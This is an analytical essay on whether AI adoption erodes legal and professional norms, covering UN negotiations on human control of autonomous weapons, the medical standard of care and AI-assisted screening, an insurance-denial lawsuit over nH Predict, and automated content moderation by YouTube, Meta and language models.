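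The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects their users could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also barred states from making or acquiring weapons incapable of lawful use, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. It called for testing in realistic simulations, limits on where and for how long a weapon could operate, and measures against automation bias.

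ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a July draft that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An earlier text had none of these requirements. They would have been a substantial addition, because a commander might be able to anticipate where a drone's explosion will do damage without being able to find out why its software mistook a tractor for a tank. Explainability and traceability would help investigators find out why after an attack.

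Delegates raised several objections to the wording at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, according to automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The British delegate argued that the terms had no distinct legal meaning and that "traceable" largely overlapped with "explainable", because tracing an output means reconstructing the data and logic behind it. Britain proposed referring simply to explainability and adding "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", arguing that what mattered was whether a weapon was predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. Singapore also supported a qualifier, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others had asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.

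Other states defended the requirements. Mexico said they provided a basis for human control and accountability, and Peru called them key to compliance with the law. Ukraine, which was fighting a war in which both sides used drones heavily, described the wording as "ordinary common sense" and argued that any responsible user would want a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

The group then dropped the requirements in stages. The revised draft no longer gave explainability the same standing as the other three terms, and a later United Nations transcript records Chile's complaint about the change. Chile, Cuba and New Zealand also regretted the loss of the provision against making or acquiring weapons that could not be used lawfully. Norway warned that the compromise was already "razor-thin". The group adopted its final report early on 5 September, with none of the four terms in it. According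 to Human Rights Watch, the report also left out references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and referred only to the law of war where earlier wording had covered all international law.

The evidence does not establish that the four terms were deleted because states argued that the requirements were infeasible. Britain, Australia and Singapore objected to unclear or absolute wording, and none of them argued that weapons could not meet the requirements. Their request for "adequate" predictability may reflect a concern that no weapon is perfectly predictable, which would be a reasonable objection to an overstated duty. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not give their reasons for removing these terms. According to the United Nations, the group's chair told delegates that numerous informal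 consultations had accompanied the formal meetings, so the decisive reasons may never have entered the public record.

The deletion also did not narrow existing law. The four requirements had been in a draft for only a few months, and the older duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid excessive harm still apply. States lost a chance to make those duties easier to enforce against users of autonomous weapons. That loss leaves civilians worse off, but it is different from a court or government deciding that an existing duty now requires less.

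The dispute over human control comes closer to erosion. The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that at the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations considered this too weak. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the September session to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", so that "control" could not be read as something a machine might exercise. The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgment and control. However, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood these words to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

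Turkey's reading is defensible, because few people think an operator must steer a missile for its entire flight. But if the words add nothing to existing law and states do not say how much control is enough, armed forces will largely decide that through their own practice. Bode recommends that states specify what each person involved is supposed to do, such as catch errors, slow a decision down or remain accountable for it. If the requirement were to catch errors, a supervisor with ten seconds and no independent information would at least clearly fail to meet it.

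By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at a conference in November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Armed forces can keep buying and using autonomous weapons in the meantime, and each new system gives them another reason to define human control as what their operators already do.

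## Medicine: the standard of care, explanation and individual judgment

The standard of care is the level of skill and caution that a doctor legally owes a patient. American law has long openly let doctors' usual practice set this standard, a power that armed forces are acquiring through practice. In most trades, a judge can find that everybody's usual practice is careless. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls the traditional exception for doctors a "unique privilege".

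### Custom and reasonable care

Where custom sets the standard of care, widely deploying an AI system can change what doctors owe patients without anyone arguing for the change. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The first hospital to replace one of them with software departs from custom and takes a legal risk. Once most hospitals have done the same, using one radiologist with software is the custom. If that radiologist then misses a woman's cancer, she can no longer win her case by showing that a second radiologist would probably have seen it, even if no court has compared the two methods.

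*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic case in which a court put reasonable care above custom. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radio sets, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the Second Circuit held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

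Forty years later, the Supreme Court of Washington applied Hand's reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists about her contact lenses for years before one of them measured the pressure in her eyes. By then she was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision to glaucoma, which he thought she had had for at least ten years. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable.

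The ruling also shows why judges usually hesitate to overrule a profession. By the court's figure, doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case, and anyone with a high reading would need further tests. The court did not estimate how many healthy people would undergo those further tests. Three concurring justices were uneasy about morally blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed, and would have held them liable without finding fault. Washington's legislature then passed a statute on the standard of care, but in *Gates v. Jensen* the state's highest court held that the *Helling* rule had survived it.

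American law is now moving some way toward Hand's position. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, finalised a new account of malpractice. It defines reasonable care as conduct that medical peers regard as competent. UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* says that custom informs this standard but does not determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) warns doctors that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

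The new wording would help the woman whose cancer the single reader missed, because a jury could ask whether competent doctors think one reader is enough. But it would help her less than Hand's rule would. Most of the doctors who answer that question will have worked with the software for years, and may sincerely regard that as competent care because it is what they know.

### Explanation or validation

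A surgeon who recommends an operation can usually tell the patient why, but when a neural network flags a shadow on a scan, it gives a score, and it may be impossible to trace how the network produced it. Some scholars concluded that medicine should stop asking for explanations and instead require proof that the system works.

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for using medical AI that doctors cannot explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London argued that requiring software to be explainable could make it less accurate for patients, and that careful testing for a defined use was a better safeguard.

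In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam added that the available explanations were poor. For instance, a heat map can show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not which features of that part mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues warned that explanations could give false confidence, and recommended thorough validation instead.

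This is only partly an infeasibility argument. London's examples suggest that medicine never required doctors to explain mechanisms, so a hospital that cannot explain how its software works has not necessarily fallen below any existing norm. Consent law, for example, mainly requires doctors to tell patients about a treatment's risks and alternatives. But explanations also help people catch mistakes, and testing is not always a substitute for them.

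*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers trained on hospital records in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home because of the model's prediction would have put them in danger. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have shown the same pattern. The researchers noticed it because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern undetected.

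A trial that tracked patients' outcomes would also have exposed the danger, though perhaps only after some patients had been harmed. So the strength of London's argument depends on what a developer means by validation. A randomised trial of patients' outcomes can justify a good deal of opacity, much more than a high score on old records can.

The warning about false confidence is more urgent now because language models will write a plausible reason for any diagnosis. A doctor can at least check that reason against the patient's chart.

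American regulators have kept both requirements but apply them to different products. Under a 2016 statute, certain software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026, but it cannot remove that condition from the statute. For products that count as devices, such as programs that analyse scans, the agency looks mainly at evidence of safety and performance, and it has cleared hundreds of image-reading systems that cannot provide an explanation for their results. The EU's AI Act will require more transparency from high-risk medical systems once those provisions apply, and European data protection law separately gives people a claim to an explanation of some automated decisions.

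The American arrangement is a fairly sensible division, since a company can offer either advice that a doctor can check or evidence that a regulator can examine. Its weakness is that the doctor may not have time to check. If a clinic allows two minutes for each patient, the doctor could in principle review the basis for the software's advice but will rarely do so, because of the clinic's own schedule.

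### nH Predict and "medically necessary" care

Health insurers must also apply an open-textured norm, which is to pay for care that is "medically necessary". A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns whether UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest insurer, let software apply it. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans, when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

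The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire staff who didn't follow it. Potter, a critic of the industry, says that internal documents from the subsidiary that built the tool set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within one per cent of the predicted length. An average for similar patients may be a good forecast and still be wrong for a man whose fracture heals slowly, and such a tight target would leave staff almost no room to approve a longer stay for him.

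UnitedHealth rejects this account. Its lawyers state in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing that summarises each side's case, that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. The company has also described nH Predict as a tool to support care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

Much of the publicity about the case repeats the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90 per cent. Medicare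 Advantage insurers in general also lose more than 80 per cent of appeals, by Potter's figures, so a high reversal rate isn't specific to this software. Still, the high rate suggests that many people who never appealed would have won.

The litigation is unlikely to settle what "medically necessary" means. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. Two contract claims survived because he could resolve them by reading the insurance documents, which told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The remaining question is whether people made the decisions, as the company had promised, not whether they gave enough weight to each patient's circumstances. The ruling would not stop the company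 from leaving that promise out of future contracts.

Although the case was filed in November 2023, it is still at an early stage. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI in claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of the major filings, which ran to 18 September, included no judgment and no decision on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other patients.

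Federal regulators have stated the norm more explicitly. Since January 2024, a Medicare rule has required these insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on factors including the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Medicare agency explained that an insurer may use software to predict how long someone will need care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. The rule came too late for Lokken, but it rules out the interpretation that an average for similar patients is enough.

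Individual review seems feasible, and nobody in this dispute argues otherwise. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Spending fifteen minutes of a doctor's time on each denial would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 445 doctors across the whole industry. An insurer that cut the review to a few seconds would save money but fail the first two tests for a justified change. If the plaintiffs are right, UnitedHealth broke the norm but did not narrow it. The greater danger is that a doctor signs every denial and the insurer counts the signature as individual attention. The rule forbids this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect without documents like those the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce.

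### One radiologist or two

The strongest medical case for relaxing a norm concerns mammograms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, but several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Sweden's MASAI trial tested an alternative by randomly assigning 105,915 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

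Among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that this difference was not quite statistically significant. The share of false alarms was 1.5 per cent in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a significant difference, and that radiologists' reading workload was 44.2 per cent lower with AI. That is roughly 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

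Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that these were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse, and it did. The trial has not yet shown whether AI support reduces deaths.

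There is therefore a good case that reading most mammograms once is a justified revision. The main argument is that it seems to serve the purpose of double reading, which is to catch cancers that one person would miss, at least as well. Double reading is still possible, since many programmes manage it and governments could train more radiologists, but the shortage is real and hospitals did not create it by buying software. Screening authorities can change the guidelines openly on published evidence. A hospital that dropped its second reader before they did so would be relying on the same trial with much less authority.

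The evidence from MASAI also comes from one version of one program, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version on Norwegian mammograms and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent. This was an improvement, but it shows that an update can change which women get a second reader. An update that made the program worse would be just as easy to miss. A guideline that allows single reading with AI should therefore also specify how hospitals must check a new version.

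Hospitals also have a choice about how to use good software. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. But two radiologists with AI as a third reader found more, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A programme with enough staff could use the technology to raise its standard instead of saving labour. If it chooses to save labour, it should not claim that the technology forced the decision.

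### When using AI creates the inability

If radiologists come to depend on the software, returning to double reading may become harder. The best-known evidence of such dependence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps on the screen. Once introduced, the software was on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

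Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

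A Norwegian trial did not confirm the result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages for the two countries are not directly comparable.

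| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change in Norway was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Timing may explain why the results differed. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. If so, what happened in Poland may be better described as a lapse of attention than as "deskilling".

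The fall may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Hurried doctors would find less with or without AI, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too, since some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Together the studies make a loss of skill plausible but don't establish how large it is or how long it lasts.

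Even a temporary loss could distort how people judge the software. Doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent without AI and 25.3 per cent with it, so AI appears to improve detection only when compared with the later unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of AI may have the same flaw if doctors in the comparison group also use AI at other times, because that use may have lowered their unaided performance.

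A clinic could use the lower figure to defend itself in court if its software failed and a doctor missed an adenoma that later became cancer. Under a custom standard, the clinic could truthfully say that doctors who normally work with AI find fewer adenomas without it, and that this doctor did no worse than the others. But the clinic chose to rely on the software, and it could have scheduled regular practice without it or postponed the examination. On the second test, therefore, the loss of skill does not justify a lower standard.

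### When AI raises the standard

Hand's reasoning about radios can also make doctors liable for not using AI. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue that once software is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, malpractice law will push hospitals to adopt it. A misdiagnosed patient will be able to say that a better method was available.

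Whether a court should impose such a duty depends on who is using the software and for what. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A jury might well conclude from this that every careful doctor uses it. But the experienced doctors in Norway did no better with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority. A general duty to use AI would make hospitals pay for software that may do little for patients of experienced doctors, much as *Helling* required a test that very few young patients needed.

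Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can also affect liability once a hospital uses it. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had detected the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. This gives radiologists a reason to act on every alert, even those they believe are false, and so to send healthy people for more tests. The participants read only short descriptions, but a real jury would hear from experts about how often the software raises false alarms.

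Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that if the standard of care keeps rising, hospitals will stop paying doctors to make diagnoses that software makes better. After some years, few people would be able to tell when the software is wrong, and the data for training its successors would consist largely of its own diagnoses. They therefore want the law to require meaningful human participation. That requirement is wasteful if the human adds nothing, which could well happen. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI working alone found about as many cancers in mammograms as two radiologists did.

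In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's group, mock jurors were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had read the scan unaided before consulting the AI than one who had read it only once, with the AI's output in view. Fear of lawsuits could encourage hospitals to keep an unaided first reading, which would keep radiologists in practice and give them a judgment of their own to compare with the software's. But the extra reading would take up some of the time that hospitals bought the software to save.

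## Content moderation: context, scale and what filters can detect

Social media companies narrowed their speech norms years before software did much of their moderating. In 2008, Facebook's moderators had about a page of guidance, which listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, but gave no reasons. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts there, recalled that her training mostly came down to deleting whatever made her feel bad. Such an open-ended norm suited a small staff of recent graduates in California who were judging posts by people much like themselves.

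As Facebook spread to other countries, it hired moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad. In 2009, Dave Willner wrote about 15,000 words of new rules so that any moderator would reach the same decision about the same post. He reasoned that forty people told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He explained that moderators can consistently delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes.

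Some proxies of this kind were too narrow and others too broad. Facebook treated a threat as credible if it specified at least three of four things: a time, a place, a method and a target. "I'm going to shoot you" has only a method and a target, so it would not have met the test, however frightening the sender. The bullying rule was too broad. Moderators couldn't see what had previously happened between two people, so they generally deleted a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who ran global policy, was certain that people abused this.

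In exchange, Facebook's decisions depended less on a moderator's mood or a user's country. Facebook narrowed its norms because it had so many posts and moderators, not because of AI. But a rule that a stranger can apply without knowing the background is also much easier to automate.

### What a filter can detect

In 2007, YouTube removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell, under its ban on gratuitous violence. YouTube put it back after journalists and protesters explained that it came from Wael Abbas, an Egyptian human rights activist, and documented police abuse. The video had no title, and a moderator could not have known from the footage alone whether it was evidence or entertainment.

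Whether speech is acceptable often depends on context. A satirist may mock bigots by writing in their voice. A newspaper may print a threat to report it. Members of a group may use a slur for themselves that would be an insult from anyone else. The same words can break the rules in another post, depending on who is speaking, to whom and why.

Matching software ignores all of this, which is sometimes harmless. Microsoft's PhotoDNA lays a grid over an image and gives each square a number, producing a signature that survives small alterations. Platforms use it to block known images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal whatever the uploader's purpose. YouTube's Content ID does something similar for copyright, where purpose matters. It can detect a thirty-second film clip but not whether the clip is part of a review.

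A classifier instead learns patterns from posts that people have already labelled, then estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. The platform chooses the score at which it removes the post. In *HateCheck* (2021), Paul Röttger and colleagues tested several such models with short posts written to isolate particular difficulties. The models relied too heavily on keywords, and often misclassified reclaimed slurs and posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Newer models are better, but simple classifiers remain attractive because a platform can afford to run them on every post.

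### Two European rulings on filters

Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens in Austria's parliament, asked Facebook in 2016 to delete a comment that insulted and defamed her. When Facebook did not, a Vienna court ordered it to stop distributing her photograph alongside the comment's claims or claims of equivalent meaning. An EU directive from 2000 forbids governments to make hosting companies monitor everything they store, so Austria's supreme court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive allowed such an order.

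In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU held that a court may, within limits, order a host to remove posts equivalent to one already found illegal. The judges reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of its message, not its particular wording. If an order covered only the exact wording, people could evade it with trivial changes, and the person defamed would have to keep going back to court. To avoid burdening the host excessively, the order must identify specific elements, such as that person's name, and it cannot cover posts worded so differently that Facebook would have to make an "independent assessment" of them. The judges considered the remaining burden acceptable because a host can use automated search tools.

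Because search tools exist, a court can order a host to do much more than remove one comment. But those tools are poor at judging meaning, so the host's duty extends only about as far as their abilities, and a clever paraphrase that any Austrian reader would understand may fall outside it. This is not clearly erosion, since whoever writes the paraphrase can still be liable for defamation and the ban on general monitoring was already nearly twenty years old.

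The ruling has a more serious gap in its protection of free speech. An order can cover identical wording no matter who posts it, so a filter might also delete a newspaper report that quotes the comment to explain the case. By the judges' own reasoning, that report could be lawful because its message is different. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2019) objects that the ruling seems to leave courts unable to require platforms to have employees review and correct filters' decisions.

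Poland raised the same problem when it challenged the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Under Article 17, a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, it makes its "best efforts" to block works that their owners have identified. Poland argued that platforms could do this only with automatic filters, which would block lawful uploads too. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU largely accepted that platforms would need such filters, noting that nobody defending the directive at the hearing could name an alternative. It held that Article 17 therefore limits freedom of expression.

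The judges nevertheless upheld it because of its safeguards. The directive protects uploads that use other people's works for quotation, criticism, parody and similar purposes. The judges stressed that platforms must actually leave lawful uploads alone, and that making their best efforts to do so is not enough. They repeated an earlier holding that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. Users must also be able to complain about a removal, and a human must review the complaint.

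The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The second CJEU judgment cites the first for the principle that platforms need not block content they would have to assess independently. That limit leaves a politician's reputation less protected, but it protects parodists. The rulings differ mainly in how the judges dealt with the filter's weaknesses. In 2019 they based the host's duty on what software could do, while in 2022 they restricted the use of software to protect users' rights.

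The 2022 approach is better for a norm that depends on context, though it may be hard to enforce. A platform may have to pay the owner of a pirated film it lets through, but it usually faces at most a complaint for blocking a parody. The EU's Digital Services Act has since reduced this imbalance a little. It bars most platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone and requires them to publish indicators of how often their automated moderation may be wrong.

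### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube normally uses software to find suspect videos and people to judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), human reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic sent many of them home in March 2020, the company let software remove videos by itself rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It knew that this would delete some videos that broke no rule. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

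Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals before and after the change, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of appeals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |

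Reinstated videos made up about 0.7 per cent of removals in the first period and 1.4 per cent in the second. The true error rate was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals. But it was probably well below 50 per cent, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, as with the Minnesota health insurance denials.

YouTube treated this arrangement as an emergency exception. It mostly withheld strikes, the penalties that count against a creator's channel, when no human had reviewed the video. In September its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said more reviewers were returning and told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reports. The newspaper itself called the machines "overzealous censors", as quoted by Nieman Lab (2020). YouTube did not argue that satire or news footage deserved less protection because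 software could not recognise it.

### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded to its filters' mistakes by limiting what it used them for. In a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that its systems had become "increasingly complicated for us to enforce" and that Meta was over-enforcing as a result. Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that up to 20 per cent of those removals might have been mistakes, according to The BayNet's *Meta Ends Fact-Checking Restrictions*.

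Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would limit its filters to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and would act on other violations only after somebody reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before a filter removed anything.

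Wrongly deleting one post in five is a good reason to rely less on a filter, but the people whom the rules protect must now report more harmful posts themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told Fortune (2025) that this worried him more than the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, because the company would no longer look for bullying, harassment and self-harm content before someone complained. A teenager may not want to report a classmate, and members of a group that exists to mock someone are unlikely to report each other.

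Besides changing how it used filters, Meta relaxed its written rules on immigration and gender, arguing that people should be able to post what they could say on television or in Congress. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, welcomed both changes. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* attributed the new policies to a wish to please Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was at first encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF later criticised Meta for applying its new tolerance selectively, particularly for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

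A company can narrow what its filters look for without changing what its rules forbid. Meta narrowed its filters and loosened its rules at the same time, but only its argument about over-enforcement depended on what its systems could do. It defended looser rules on immigration and gender by appealing to values, so critics should respond with arguments about values.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content changed little for most problem areas. One exception was bullying and harassment, which rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 per cent after a spike in March.

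These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. If Meta had removed half as many posts, its mistakes would have halved even if each decision were no more accurate. Prevalence also depends on the rules in force. An insult that broke the rules in December and was allowed in February would no longer count as a violation, however many people saw it. A company can therefore narrow a norm and then report that compliance has held steady.

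### Moderation by language models

Language models could reverse part of what Facebook did in 2009, because a platform can give them a policy in ordinary words along with the conversation around a post. Meta said in January 2025 that it would use more generative AI in moderation, and by the spring it reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that reads a platform's policy each time it classifies a post, so the platform can change a rule without training a new classifier. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate, and that running its model on every post might cost too much.

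The choice of model can matter as much as the policy. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people to seven moderation systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Some systems treated a slur as harmful even in a positive sentence, while others gave more weight to context. Newer systems have probably overtaken all seven, and the sentences lacked the history of a real conversation. Still, a platform that switches supplier could unintentionally change how it treats reclaimed slurs.

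In Katz and Zamir's 2026 experiments, a short instruction sharply changed models' decisions, so a platform that told a model to "consider context" might get a much larger change than it wanted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may settle on one meaning of a contested term while people are still arguing about it. "Hateful" is such a term, and members of the group that a post concerns often disagree about it.

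Better models also don't solve the problem of missing information. Facebook's early moderators would have understood a bullying campaign if they could have seen it. A platform can now give a model two people's earlier messages in seconds, but this costs money and means searching private conversations. A company that declines to do this has made a choice about cost and privacy, and cannot fairly claim that AI is unable to detect the bullying it misses.

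### Are errors at scale unavoidable?

Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, has long argued that good content moderation is impossible at scale. This is certainly true if it means that no large platform can avoid mistakes. But that doesn't mean a platform has to make as many mistakes as it does, or that they have to keep harming the same people.

Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day, and 100,000 of them break a rule. With a low threshold, a filter flags 95 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the acceptable posts. With a high threshold, it flags 60 per cent of the violations and 0.01 per cent of the acceptable posts. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical when violations are rare.

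| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations left up | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95,000 | 5,000 | 999,000 | 91% |
| High | 60,000 | 40,000 | 9,990 | 14% |

No threshold avoids both kinds of error. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms should admit this and justify the errors they choose. She says they should judge a restriction by whether it is proportionate to the harm it prevents and how likely mistakes are, instead of treating each post as a separate contest of rights. A low threshold might be justified for videos that recruit terrorists but not for rude jokes. Hendrix (2022) introduced an interview with her by asking whether lawmakers misunderstood how moderation works. Her later writing criticises laws that rely mainly on individual appeals. On YouTube, appeals covered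 fewer than 3 per cent of removals, which supports her criticism.

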